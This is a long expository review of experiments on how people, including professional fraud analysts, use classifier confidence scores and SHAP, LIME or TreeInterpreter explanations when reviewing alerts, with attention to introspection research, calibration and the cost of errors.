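The estimate for agreement, −7.17 with an interval from −13.47 to −0.87, unexpectedly suggests that participants did worse on alerts where the classifier's reasons matched people's intuition. An increase of 0.1 in agreement would take a participant from 60% right to 42%. Persuasive charts can't explain this, because in this model the estimate describes participants who saw no chart. Perhaps people who weigh the features as the classifier does also make the same mistakes, and so fail to catch its false alerts. But the p-value of 0.026 would be significant at a threshold of 0.05 and is not at 0.005. Only 14 alerts went into the analysis of the replies, so a few unusual cases could produce such a slope. Another experiment is needed before this can be treated as a finding.

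### Which features the charts brought up

To analyse the written reasons, the researchers counted how many replies to each alert contained each word. If the share differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two conditions, they read the replies. They checked 20 words this way. Some differences were only matters of spelling, such as "study time" and "studytime", and some participants had mentioned a feature in order to reject it, like the one who wrote "I do not take into account that much the failures = 0". In five of the 14 alerts, the chart did seem to have changed the reasoning:

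| Feature | SHAP value | Replies that discuss it, without SHAP | Replies that discuss it, with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of absences (set A) | 0.08 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 11 of 29 (38%) |
| Previous failure | 0.05 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| Higher education | −0.08 | 1 of 17 (6%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| Number of absences (set B) | 0.04 | 3 of 30 (10%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Paid maths classes | −0.01 | 1 of 28 (4%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

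Over the five alerts, the share rises from 10% to 35%. Both groups could see the number of absences in the pupil's data, so the chart added no new facts about the pupil. Weerts and colleagues conclude that large SHAP values can draw attention to feature values that people would otherwise ignore.

The researchers found no feature that was mentioned less often when the chart appeared. Some should have been if chance had produced the gaps, so this is evidence that the gaps are real. The evidence for each individual row is much weaker, because each contains only a few dozen replies and is in the table because someone searched many words for large differences. Taken separately, none of the five would pass the 0.005 threshold that the researchers used for their other tests.

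The size of the SHAP value also explains less than their conclusion suggests. The largest values in this dataset were typically between 0.07 and 0.11, and only two of the five rows fall in that range. Paid maths classes had a value of −0.01, which would barely show as a bar, yet mentions of them still rose from 4% to 25%. A feature's presence in the chart may matter as well as the length of its bar. Or the chart may mainly have supplied vocabulary. The "studytime" example suggests that participants could take their wording from the screen, and someone who has just read "absences" beside a bar is more likely to write it down.

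Counting how often participants mention a factor doesn't show how much it influenced their decisions. Two participants might both write "many absences", one because the absences determined their decision and the other because they seemed worth adding after the participant had already decided based on past failures.

### Can people know why they decided?

Psychologists have argued for half a century about how far to trust the reasons people give for their choices. The best-known sceptical paper is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of its studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had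 mattered.

Another study they describe is closer to alert review, because it involved a number that people could use or ignore. Sixty psychology students estimated how people had behaved, on average, in three experiments. Some of them first learned how one randomly chosen participant had behaved. This information had a very strong effect on their estimates for some experiments and none for others, but the students reported the same moderate reliance on it every time. Reviewers who say they "took the score into account" could be equally unable to tell a large influence from none.

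People may also report influences that didn't exist. In another study, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a decision by judging what would plausibly cause it, not by remembering how they made it. In several studies, people who had only read a description of the experiment named much the same influences as those who had taken part. On this account, reports are accurate when the real influence is both noticeable and plausible. The confidence score is prominent and obviously relevant to the answer, so students would probably name it whether or not it had affected them. They would probably not mention an influence like the previous alert or a bar's position in the chart. One way to test the 22 group reports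 would have been to ask students who had never done the task to guess which evidence was most useful. If they too had put feature values first and the score second, we would have learned little from the reports that we couldn't have guessed.

The sceptics acknowledged that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies don't show that people could never report their reasoning accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that the stocking study tests whether people know what caused their thinking, not whether they know what they were thinking. A reviewer may clearly remember comparing the device with the purchase history without knowing that three frauds in a row had made the device look worse.

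Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, explain the failures by what people had been asked to report. In their model, people can report what is in short-term memory, roughly the few items they are attending to at the moment, and can retrieve some of what they attended to a little earlier. If a question concerns something they never attended to, such as the cause of a preference, they have to infer an answer. The wording of the question also matters. A "yes" to "Did you use the score?" is weak evidence that a reviewer used it, since anyone could give that answer without remembering anything. A reviewer who says unprompted, "0.70, that's high, let me look at the account history", provides much stronger evidence.

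### Thinking aloud, writing at once and looking back

The model is a reason to have people think aloud while they work. Because they only put into words what they are already attending to, speaking should slow them down without changing their decisions. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011) tested this in a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had practically no effect on performance (r = −0.03), but people asked to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than people who worked in silence.

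The average can hide large effects on particular tasks. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had 24 students solve four kinds of problem, sometimes silently and sometimes while thinking aloud. Thinking aloud made no significant difference to accuracy on anagrams or puzzles with patterns of shapes. It lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when students added three-digit numbers in their heads, which the theory allows because speaking uses short-term memory needed for the sums. It raised accuracy by 20 points when they chose the better of two gambles, which the theory does not predict. Choosing a gamble meant combining a probability with a sum of money, much as a fraud reviewer weighs a score against the cost of refusing an honest customer. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should check each task against a silent group instead of relying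 on the theory.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, either to predict incomes or to guess people's professions from short biographies. Participants judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again while thinking aloud, with the classifier's prediction and an explanation in front of them. The explanation was a LIME display of feature weights for half of the cases and a pair of similar past cases with their outcomes for the other half.

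The recordings contain the same uses of explanations as the students' group reports, and also show when each occurs. Participants with a strong opinion often paid little attention to the classifier. One participant, knowing that truck drivers can earn good money, said they would ignore the prediction. Participants with a weak opinion studied the explanation more closely for signs of a mistake and tended to accept the prediction if they found none. One of them, unsure about an unfamiliar occupation, looked at the weights for a long time, found nothing unbelievable and went along with the classifier. The group reports might have described this as an intuitive explanation that confirmed the prediction, but the recording shows, less reassuringly, that the participant couldn't think of an objection.

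The recordings also support the idea that charts draw people's attention to features they had overlooked. One participant had already reached the same answer as the classifier, then saw the chart and remarked on how much weight the classifier gave to age. Chen and colleagues describe judging such weights as an extra step that the explanation adds to the decision. With feature weights, participants were no more accurate than they had been alone, and they accepted too many wrong predictions. They did better with the similar cases. The classifier gave no confidence score, so the study offers no evidence on how much people rely on a score compared with feature weights.

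Writing down reasons straight after each decision, as in the grades experiment, leaves less time for forgetting than a group report does. However, Ericsson and Simon warn against asking directly for reasons, because it invites people to construct an answer. They recommend asking people to report whatever they can remember of their thoughts, but even these reports may be unreliable. Russo and colleagues had students sometimes work silently and recall their thoughts as soon as they had answered. Compared with what students said while working, these accounts showed substantial forgetting or invention in all four tasks. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) also found that reports made during a decision contained more material and revealed more of its steps than reports made afterwards.

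Asking for a reason after every alert can also change later decisions. From the second alert on, participants in the grades experiment knew they would have to justify their decisions, and they may have looked harder for something to write. This applied with and without SHAP, so it doesn't bias the comparison in an obvious direction, but it could have shrunk the difference. People who have to explain their decisions may examine the features so thoroughly that a SHAP chart adds little.

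What people say after a whole session is the least reliable evidence of how they made individual decisions. By then they have forgotten most of the detail, and Ericsson and Simon note that people may answer a general question from their knowledge of how they *ought* to do the task. A designer can still use the 22 reports to learn what students consider legitimate evidence, which reasons they would offer to a manager, and how they interpret a SHAP chart when they have time to discuss it.

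All three methods may capture less from professionals than from students. With practice, people carry out the steps of a task automatically, which leaves nothing in short-term memory to report. An analyst who has reviewed thousands of payments may recognise a fraud at a glance but be able to say little about how. Researchers have interviewed fraud analysts and recorded clinicians thinking aloud, and both groups are likely to do parts of their work automatically.

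### Comparing what people say with what they do

How reviewers rank the evidence also depends on the task and on what the screen shows. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowd workers to check claims, each shown with an AI system's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open the two documents behind the verdict, and most also received a written explanation of the verdict or of the certainty. They decided whether to use the verdict or do more research, and reported which information they had used. They overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, whether the system was right or wrong and whether its certainty was high or low. Like the students who preferred feature values, they ranked the material under review above the system's assessment of it.

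The explanation ranked above the score instead, however, in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that appears to analyse the same experiment further. Among decisions for which people said they hadn't used the documents, they reported relying on the explanation in 59%, the verdict in 48%, the certainty score in 40% and their own knowledge in 27%. Written paragraphs may be easier to use than bars. The 59% may also include some reliance on the score, because the explanation box in the control condition merely restated the verdict and the certainty.

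People agreed with the system less often when they said they had used the documents (50% of the time) than otherwise (64%). The documents may not have caused this difference, since people chose when to use them and may have done so mainly when they already doubted the system's verdict.

Before their main study, Warren and colleagues asked a few people to think aloud while judging whether claims were true. The participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction and added a time limit. People's reports of what they rely on depend partly on what the experiment requires them to look at.

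In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants generally welcomed explanations of the software's advice, and four linked them to a greater willingness to act on it. Eye tracking showed that participants spent more time looking at the part of the screen with the explanation and less time looking at the shift plan itself. But they didn't accept significantly more of the advice, and they were no more confident in their decisions. Interviews or eye tracking alone would have suggested that the explanations mattered.

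Self-reports can still be informative. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Participants then gave numerical weights for how much each attribute had counted. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices, using statistical models that allowed for people who simplify, for instance by looking at only one attribute. The average correlation between a participant's stated and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Earlier research had typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools.

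Many participants in the studies of homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high without those participants (0.75 and 0.82). Other people saw each participant's choices and were paid for accurately estimating the weights, but they did worse than the participants. So the participants knew something about their choices that an outsider couldn't infer, contrary to what Nisbett and Wilson found. The findings may differ because people had to report different kinds of reasons. Kitchen quality is a noticeable and sensible reason to prefer a home, but position is not a sensible reason to prefer a pair of stockings.

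The score and the features of an alert resemble kitchen quality in this respect, so there is some hope that reviewers could report fairly well how much weight they give each. But choosing a home is a matter of taste, whereas a reviewer has to be right about a fact. Morris and colleagues could check people's reports only because they varied the attributes and recorded many choices by each person. The income and grades experiments varied whether the chart was shown, but never varied the score independently of the case.

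Such a test could be simple for the gift-card order. One hundred reviewers would see the order with a score of 0.60, and another hundred would see it with a score of 0.80. If 45 of the first group and 65 of the second refused the order, the score would have changed the decisions of about 20 in every hundred reviewers, whatever reasons they wrote down. A SHAP chart complicates the test because its bars and base value add up to the score. The researcher would have to change a bar to change the score, and then couldn't tell which change had persuaded the reviewers.

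## Do people follow the score more when it deserves it?

To measure the effect of a confidence score, Zhang and colleagues had 72 crowd workers predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Only half of the workers saw the model's confidence score for each case.

Each case was a table of eight features, such as age, occupation and marital status. To help participants who knew little about incomes, the table also showed how many in ten people with each value earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more. They made their own prediction, saw the model's information, chose between their answer and the model's, and then learned the correct answer. A correct final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2 cents.

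Participants saw the score as a statement that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers checked the model's calibration and found it very good. The score was the model's probability for whichever answer it predicted, so it ran from 50% to 100% and covered predictions of low incomes as well as high ones. Each participant judged eight cases from each ten-point range of scores, so they saw many more uncertain cases than they would have in a random sample.

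### Switching to the model's answer

The main measure was the switch percentage, which counts only the cases where the person and the model disagree at first:

$$\text{switch percentage} = 100 \times \frac{\text{disagreements in which the person adopts the model's answer}}{\text{all disagreements}}.$$

Someone who disagrees with the model on 15 cases and adopts its answer in 6 of them has a switch percentage of 40%. Half of the participants had to decide whether to hand each case over to the model without seeing its prediction. For them, the measure was the share of all cases they handed over.

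Participants who saw no score switched at about the same rate whether the model was sure or unsure. Those who saw the score switched more often overall (p = 0.035), and nearly all the increase came from cases with scores above 80%. Between 50% and 80% the score made little difference, although people seemed to follow the model slightly less when they saw a score below 60%. The pattern was the same for participants who handed cases over blind. The scores were calibrated, so people who saw them followed the model more when it was more likely to be right.

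Switch percentage has two weaknesses. It counts a change from right to wrong the same as a change from wrong to right, so *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) also reports how often people make each kind of change. Switch percentage also depends on how sure people are of their own answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles with an AI's help. When they disagreed with the AI, each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%.

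*Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) found the same in a modified version of the income task with 112 crowd workers. Participants reported relying on the model 7.8% less when they were confident themselves, but only 2.4% more when the model was confident. Papantonis and Belle argue that researchers should treat switching as a measure of reliance, not trust, since people may adopt an answer simply because they have no idea of their own.

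### Why accuracy did not improve

In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants working alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. Seeing the model's score did not significantly change the accuracy of their final answers. Participants were less accurate than the model at every score level, although the researchers had expected them to do better than the model when its score was low. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so participants who sensibly distrusted a score of 55% had no better answer of their own.

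At high scores the model was worth following, but participants usually agreed with it already, so there was little accuracy to gain. As an invented example, suppose the model is right on 90% of the 16 highest-scoring cases, the participant is right on 75%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 4.8 cases on average, and the model is right in 3.6 of those. If seeing the score makes the participant switch to the model's answer in 70% of disagreements instead of 40%, that adds 1.44 switches, of which 1.08 correct a wrong answer and 0.36 replace a right one. The net gain is 0.72 correct answers in 40 cases, or just under two percentage points. Two groups of 36 people could easily differ by that much by chance, so the experiment can't rule out a small benefit. A larger benefit would probably require people to know something that the model does not.

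Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, gave 94 people cases from the same census data and also found that showing the scores did not improve accuracy. The model was right on six of the ten cases whose scores averaged 60%, and on nine of the ten whose scores averaged 90%. People who saw the scores accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who did not, but they also rejected more correct ones. The scores made them more cautious overall, whereas Zhang and colleagues' participants became more willing to switch. Ma and colleagues suggest that the scores reminded people that the model was uncertain.

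### SHAP charts without a score

In a second experiment, with only nine participants, Zhang and colleagues showed SHAP charts instead of the score. They compared this group with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that saw only the model's prediction and one that also saw the score.

Switching rose with the confidence score only in the group that could see the score. With SHAP or the prediction alone, it stayed at about the same level whether the model's confidence was high or low. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.457), though it was slightly lower with SHAP.

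Nine people are too few to show that SHAP has no effect. If they disagreed with the model on four cases in ten, the switch percentage at each score level came from about 29 decisions. A percentage near 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 points, or more if some participants switched much more readily than others, so a moderate rise in switching at higher scores could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers also recruited the SHAP group separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

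The published p-values overstate the evidence for a difference between the score and SHAP. The overall comparison of the three groups gave p = 0.028, but the follow-up comparison between score and SHAP gave p < 0.001. With three groups of nine, a follow-up test that counts each person once cannot give so small a p-value when the overall result is 0.028. The follow-up test probably treated several measurements from the same person as independent.

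### Calibrating the score, then adjusting it

Zhang and colleagues used a calibrated score throughout. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibration itself changes what people do. In their first task, 150 crowd workers saw a forecast of the chance of rain and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 workers played loan officers. They read about a borrower, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, saw the system's estimate of the chance of repayment, and could then revise their rating. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

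The researchers compared a neural network's original scores with calibrated ones. Calibration cut the average gap between scores and observed frequencies from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. They measured the effect on behaviour by correlating each participant's ratings with the displayed probabilities. Calibration alone raised this correlation marginally for rain and lowered it slightly for loans.

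The small effect is unsurprising, because the original scores were off by only six to nine percentage points on average. People choosing between five ratings would have had trouble noticing an error that small. The result is weak evidence about a classifier as badly distorted as the one Liu trained on undersampled data, where the gap was 0.395.

Another version adjusted the calibrated scores for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The theory describes the perceived probability as

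$$w(p) = \frac{p^\gamma}{\bigl(p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States, and used an approximate inverse of the formula to choose a number that people should perceive as the true probability. The adjustment has a large effect on the display:

| Calibrated probability | Displayed probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
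| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 90% | almost 100% |

In both tasks, people's ratings followed these adjusted scores more closely than the original or calibrated scores (p < 0.05). Their stated trust in the system did not change significantly. The researchers also tested similar adjusted scores with random outcomes. Ratings followed those scores significantly less closely, so 20 cases with feedback were enough for people to start discounting a score that did not predict the outcome.

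The correlation measures how closely people followed the number on the screen, so a higher correlation doesn't show that the adjustment improved decisions. It may not show that the theory of perception is right either, because the adjustment spreads the probabilities out, and people may find it easier to respond differently to 56% and 85% than to 50% and 70%.

On an alert screen, the adjustment would also undo the calibration. A reviewer with a threshold of 80%, as in the earlier example of unequal costs, would refuse an order with a 70% chance of fraud because the screen would show 85%.

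### When the score is too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) deliberately misstated an AI's confidence scores for some participants. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with the AI's advice. The AI was 70% accurate for every group, but its scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

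| Average score | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the scores were ten points too high or too low, people lost roughly two fifths of the benefit. Only 29% of the group with low scores and 26% of the group with high scores recognised that the scores were wrong.

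In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the scores were too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of those shown inaccurate scores now recognised the error, but they also trusted the AI's predictions less and rejected more of its good advice. The extra information did not significantly improve the results. Simply warning reviewers that a score is too high may therefore lead them to distrust the whole system instead of correcting the number.

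People can learn the correction from experience under favourable conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right about which colour was most common in a cloud of moving dots. The colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence score was the only useful clue. Participants judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

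| Scores | Accuracy, first 10 cases | Accuracy, last 10 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

To describe this learning, Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which a person turns the displayed score *c* into a perceived chance *v* that the AI is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

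Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is their sensitivity to the score. Both change after each piece of feedback. At the start, people treated a score of 50% as about a 65% chance that the AI was right. By the end, they treated the same score as a 13% chance if the scores had been too high and a 92% chance if they had been too low. Reversed scores were much harder to learn. Of the people who saw them, 44% were still no more than 60% accurate over the last 20 cases, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

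As in alert review, people in this task judged whether a prediction was correct, but learning was unusually easy. An ideal observer could have reached 97% accuracy from the score alone, and feedback was immediate. The gift-card shop's reviewers would have much less to learn from, because their feedback is late and incomplete, and drift could change the right correction before they learned it.

In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, 130 people monitored an image classifier and performed better when its confidence was calibrated than when its confidence was high regardless of accuracy.

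### Percentages and words

A screen could also express the score in words, such as "probably fraud". Most of the recent evidence on wording comes from chatbots. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged answers lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, but did not help them pick out the wrong ones or make them more accurate. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people can find precise numbers hard to interpret, but their reactions to verbal uncertainty depend heavily on the exact phrasing.

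Verbal labels also discard information. If the shop labelled every score from 0.50 to 0.80 "possible fraud", reviewers would see the same words on alerts that are true 51% of the time and alerts that are true 83% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' "N times out of 10" avoids this problem and is easy to read, but they didn't compare it with a percentage, so their experiment doesn't show that the wording helped.

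### The model's track record

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's overall accuracy influenced people more than its scores did. They asked 1,224 crowd workers to predict whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Some workers saw model scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and others saw scores between 0.8 and 1. The researchers also told each worker that the model had been either 60% or 90% accurate in earlier tests. After the first 20 cases, each worker learned that the model had been right on either 55% or 95% of them, then judged 20 more.

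The table gives the effects on those last 20 cases as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Higher scores | Higher stated accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the predictions are correct | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Switching to the model's answer | no clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
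| Self-reported trust | no clear effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

People shown higher scores thought the predictions more likely to be correct, but they didn't switch more often. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that participants treated accuracy as a fact and the score as only the model's estimate. They also suggest that people may not switch until their belief that a prediction is right passes some threshold. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the thesis on fact-checking, high AI certainty made people more confident in their decisions, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

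The conflict with Zhang and colleagues is smaller than it looks because the two experiments compared different things. Zhang and colleagues showed each person scores from 50% to 100% and found that people switched more on cases with high scores. Rechkemmer and Yin compared people who saw only high scores with people who saw only lower ones. Someone who never sees a score below 80% may come to find 85% unimpressive but still follow 98% more readily, and Rechkemmer and Yin's main comparisons could not detect that difference.

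The scores also deserved less attention in the speed-dating experiment. In the last 20 cases, every group saw the same predictions, 16 of them correct, whether the attached scores were high or low. Participants with high scores therefore had no better reason to switch than the others. Participants who had seen the model get 95% of the 20 earlier cases right had no better reason either, but they switched much more. They were relying on its earlier accuracy, which it did not maintain in the last 20 cases.

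Finally, participants in Zhang and colleagues' study learned the outcome of every case, so they could see that high scores were usually right. Those in Rechkemmer and Yin's study got only a summary after the first 20 cases, and the model's overall accuracy stayed on screen beside each score.

Overall figures of this kind may distract people from the score. In Papantonis and Belle's experiment, people who saw only the prediction and its score reported relying on the model 9.8% more when the score was high. This difference almost disappeared in the groups that also saw how well the model did on high and low incomes in general. When people in these groups were unsure and the model was confident, they switched to its answer in 89% of disagreements if it predicted a low income, where its record was good, and in 41% if it predicted a high one. With the score alone, the figures were 60% and 57%.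 There were too few disagreements for a reliable statistical test. If the effect is real, a shop that displayed its overall precision of 67% on every alert might lead reviewers to doubt the alerts scored 0.90, even though 97% of those are fraud.

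## Do fraud analysts decide better with a score, an explanation or both?

Most participants in the experiments on confidence scores were crowd workers, who knew little about the cases they judged. Professional fraud analysts know much more, and three studies have tested them on real payments. Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, took part in all three, and two of its researchers, Sérgio Jesus and Pedro Bizarro, co-wrote each one. Amarasinghe and colleagues reran the study by Jesus and colleagues with the same merchant and the same three analysts. The two sets of results are therefore not independent, but comparing them shows how much an experiment's design can affect its conclusion.

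### When half the payments are frauds

Jesus and colleagues had the analysts approve or refuse payments with the data alone, then with the score added, and finally with both the score and an explanation added. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter, which works on models built from decision trees, follows a case down each tree and credits a feature with the change in output wherever the tree splits on it. The researchers chose the payments so that about half were fraudulent.

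| Screen | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 s |
| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 31% | 12% | 46 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 59% | 27% | 10% | 50 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 26% | 13% | 43 s |

With the score, the analysts took a quarter less time but were barely more accurate than chance. Explanations restored much of the lost accuracy, though the analysts were still most accurate with the data alone.

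The evidence for the drop in accuracy is weak. Its p-value was 0.08, which counts as significant only because the researchers set their threshold at 0.10. At that threshold, one in ten comparisons would come out as significant even if the choice of screen made no difference.

The drop in accuracy also comes partly from an uneven split of frauds between the two samples. The published percentages match 92 frauds in 200 payments for the data-only screen and 104 frauds in 196 payments for the screen with the score. The analysts approved exactly three quarters of the payments without the score and more than three quarters with it, so they were more likely to be wrong on a sample with more frauds. If half the payments in each sample had been frauds, the same recall and false positive rates would give accuracies of 60% without the score and 53% with it. The 95% confidence interval for that difference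 runs from a loss of 16 percentage points to a gain of 1.

None of the explanations improved accuracy significantly over the score. Jesus and colleagues chose their sample sizes to detect differences of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter often explained the same score with different features. Each explanation listed six features, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter had only 53% of them in common. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 24%. LIME used 34 of the model's 111 features, and one of them appeared in 90% of its explanations. The analysts rated LIME significantly lower than the other two for helping them decide faster, and they also took longer with it.

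### The same analysts at a realistic fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues objected that analysts at this merchant never face a queue in which half the payments are frauds. In their experiment, 15% of payments were frauds, as in the merchant's own data. They showed 500 payments in each arm (an experimental condition with its own version of the screen) and let the analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They also added two arms with placebo explanations. The version published in 2024 reports the same results.

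The analysis assumes that the senior colleague always decides correctly and takes ten minutes, which count towards the decision time. The last column of the table subtracts those ten minutes to estimate how long the analysts themselves spent on a payment. This estimate was calculated from the published figures and does not appear in the paper.

| Screen | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Escalated | Average time | Analyst's own time |
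|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 77% | 49% | 19% | 5.9% | 79 s | 44 s |
| Data and score | 82% | 49% | 12% | 2.2% | 51 s | 38 s |
| With SHAP | 82% | 38% | 11% | 3.2% | 67 s | 48 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 81% | 41% | 12% | 2.8% | 66 s | 49 s |
| With LIME | 83% | 39% | 8% | 2.6% | 58 s | 42 s |
| With random features | 83% | 39% | 10% | 1.2% | 56 s | 49 s |
| With irrelevant features | 81% | 30% | 10% | 1.6% | 62 s | 53 s |

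The score cut the average decision time from 79 to 51 seconds (p = 0.0001). About 22 seconds of that saving came from fewer escalations, and only about 6 from the analysts' own time. Managers would still welcome the change, since senior analysts' time is expensive, but the size of the saving depends on the assumption that each escalation takes ten minutes.

Accuracy rose by almost 6 points with the score (p = 0.03), because the analysts refused fewer honest customers. They caught the same share of frauds as before.

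Adding an explanation to the score did not significantly change accuracy, recall or the false positive rate. Analysts took 16 seconds longer with SHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). They took 6 seconds longer with LIME, which was not a significant difference.

The analysts still became more confident in their decisions. After each payment, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They gave the top rating 12% of the time with the data alone and 24% with the score. With explanations, they gave it 27% of the time for SHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME, and the increases over the score alone were significant for TreeInterpreter and LIME. The analysts also rated the information they received as good (4 or 5) more often with an explanation, on 60% to 68% of payments compared with 54% with the score.

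Favourable ratings are therefore poor evidence that an explanation helps, yet researchers still rely on them. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026), five audit professionals rated SHAP explanations of 20 flagged transactions 4.3 out of 5 on average. The analysts in the merchant's experiment might have given similar ratings to explanations that slowed them down.

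### Why the two experiments disagree about the score

Jesus and colleagues found that the score lowered analysts' accuracy, while Amarasinghe and colleagues found that the score raised it. The results probably differ because the experiments had different shares of frauds. Analysts in both experiments approved most payments, which reduces accuracy far more when half the payments are frauds than when 15% are.

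Recall and the false positive rate can be used to correct for this. Suppose frauds had made up 15% of the payments in the earlier experiment and the analysts had made each kind of error at the same rate:

| Screen | Jesus and colleagues, adjusted to 15% frauds | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 77% | 77% |
| Data and score | 72% | 82% |
| Data, score and explanation | 78% to 81% | 81% to 83% |

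The adjusted results are close for every screen except the one that shows the score without an explanation, so the fraud rate alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect few frauds may judge badly when half the payments are fraudulent. But the analysts faced that mix in every stage of the earlier experiment, so it doesn't readily explain why they did badly mainly in the second stage. Chance may partly explain the low figure, which is based on only 196 decisions. In the later experiment, the analysts also had more experience with the experimental screens and could escalate the payments they found hardest.

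If the low figure was partly due to chance, so was the apparent gain from explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues say that Jesus and colleagues found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain was not significant. The two experiments therefore disagree less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest about whether explanations improve accuracy over the score alone.

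### What an error costs

At a fraud rate of 15%, someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time. The analysts were less accurate than that in every arm, but the merchant wouldn't want to replace them with a policy that lets every fraud through.

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured errors in money. Their Percent Dollar Regret (PDR) is the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned:

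$$\text{PDR} = \frac{(\beta + \delta\lambda)\,V_{\text{honest, refused}} + \alpha\,V_{\text{fraud, approved}}}{(1+\lambda)\,V_{\text{honest}}}.$$

Each *V* is the total dollar value of the payments described in its subscript. The researchers chose the other values after analysing the merchant's data and talking to the analysts:

- λ = 3 is a customer's future business as a multiple of the current purchase. Customers came back 2.3 times a year on average.
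- β = 0.5 is the chance that a refused customer gives up on the purchase instead of paying with another card.
- δ = 0.1 is the chance that the customer never returns.
- α stands for the cost of a missed fraud, which the researchers put at three times the value of the payment.

So an honest $100 sale is worth $400 in the long run. Refusing it costs $80 on average, $50 from the chance of losing the sale and $30 from the chance of losing the customer. Approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs $300. By the same rule that sets a classifier's threshold, refusing a payment saves money on average when its chance of fraud is above 80/(80 + 300), or about 21%.

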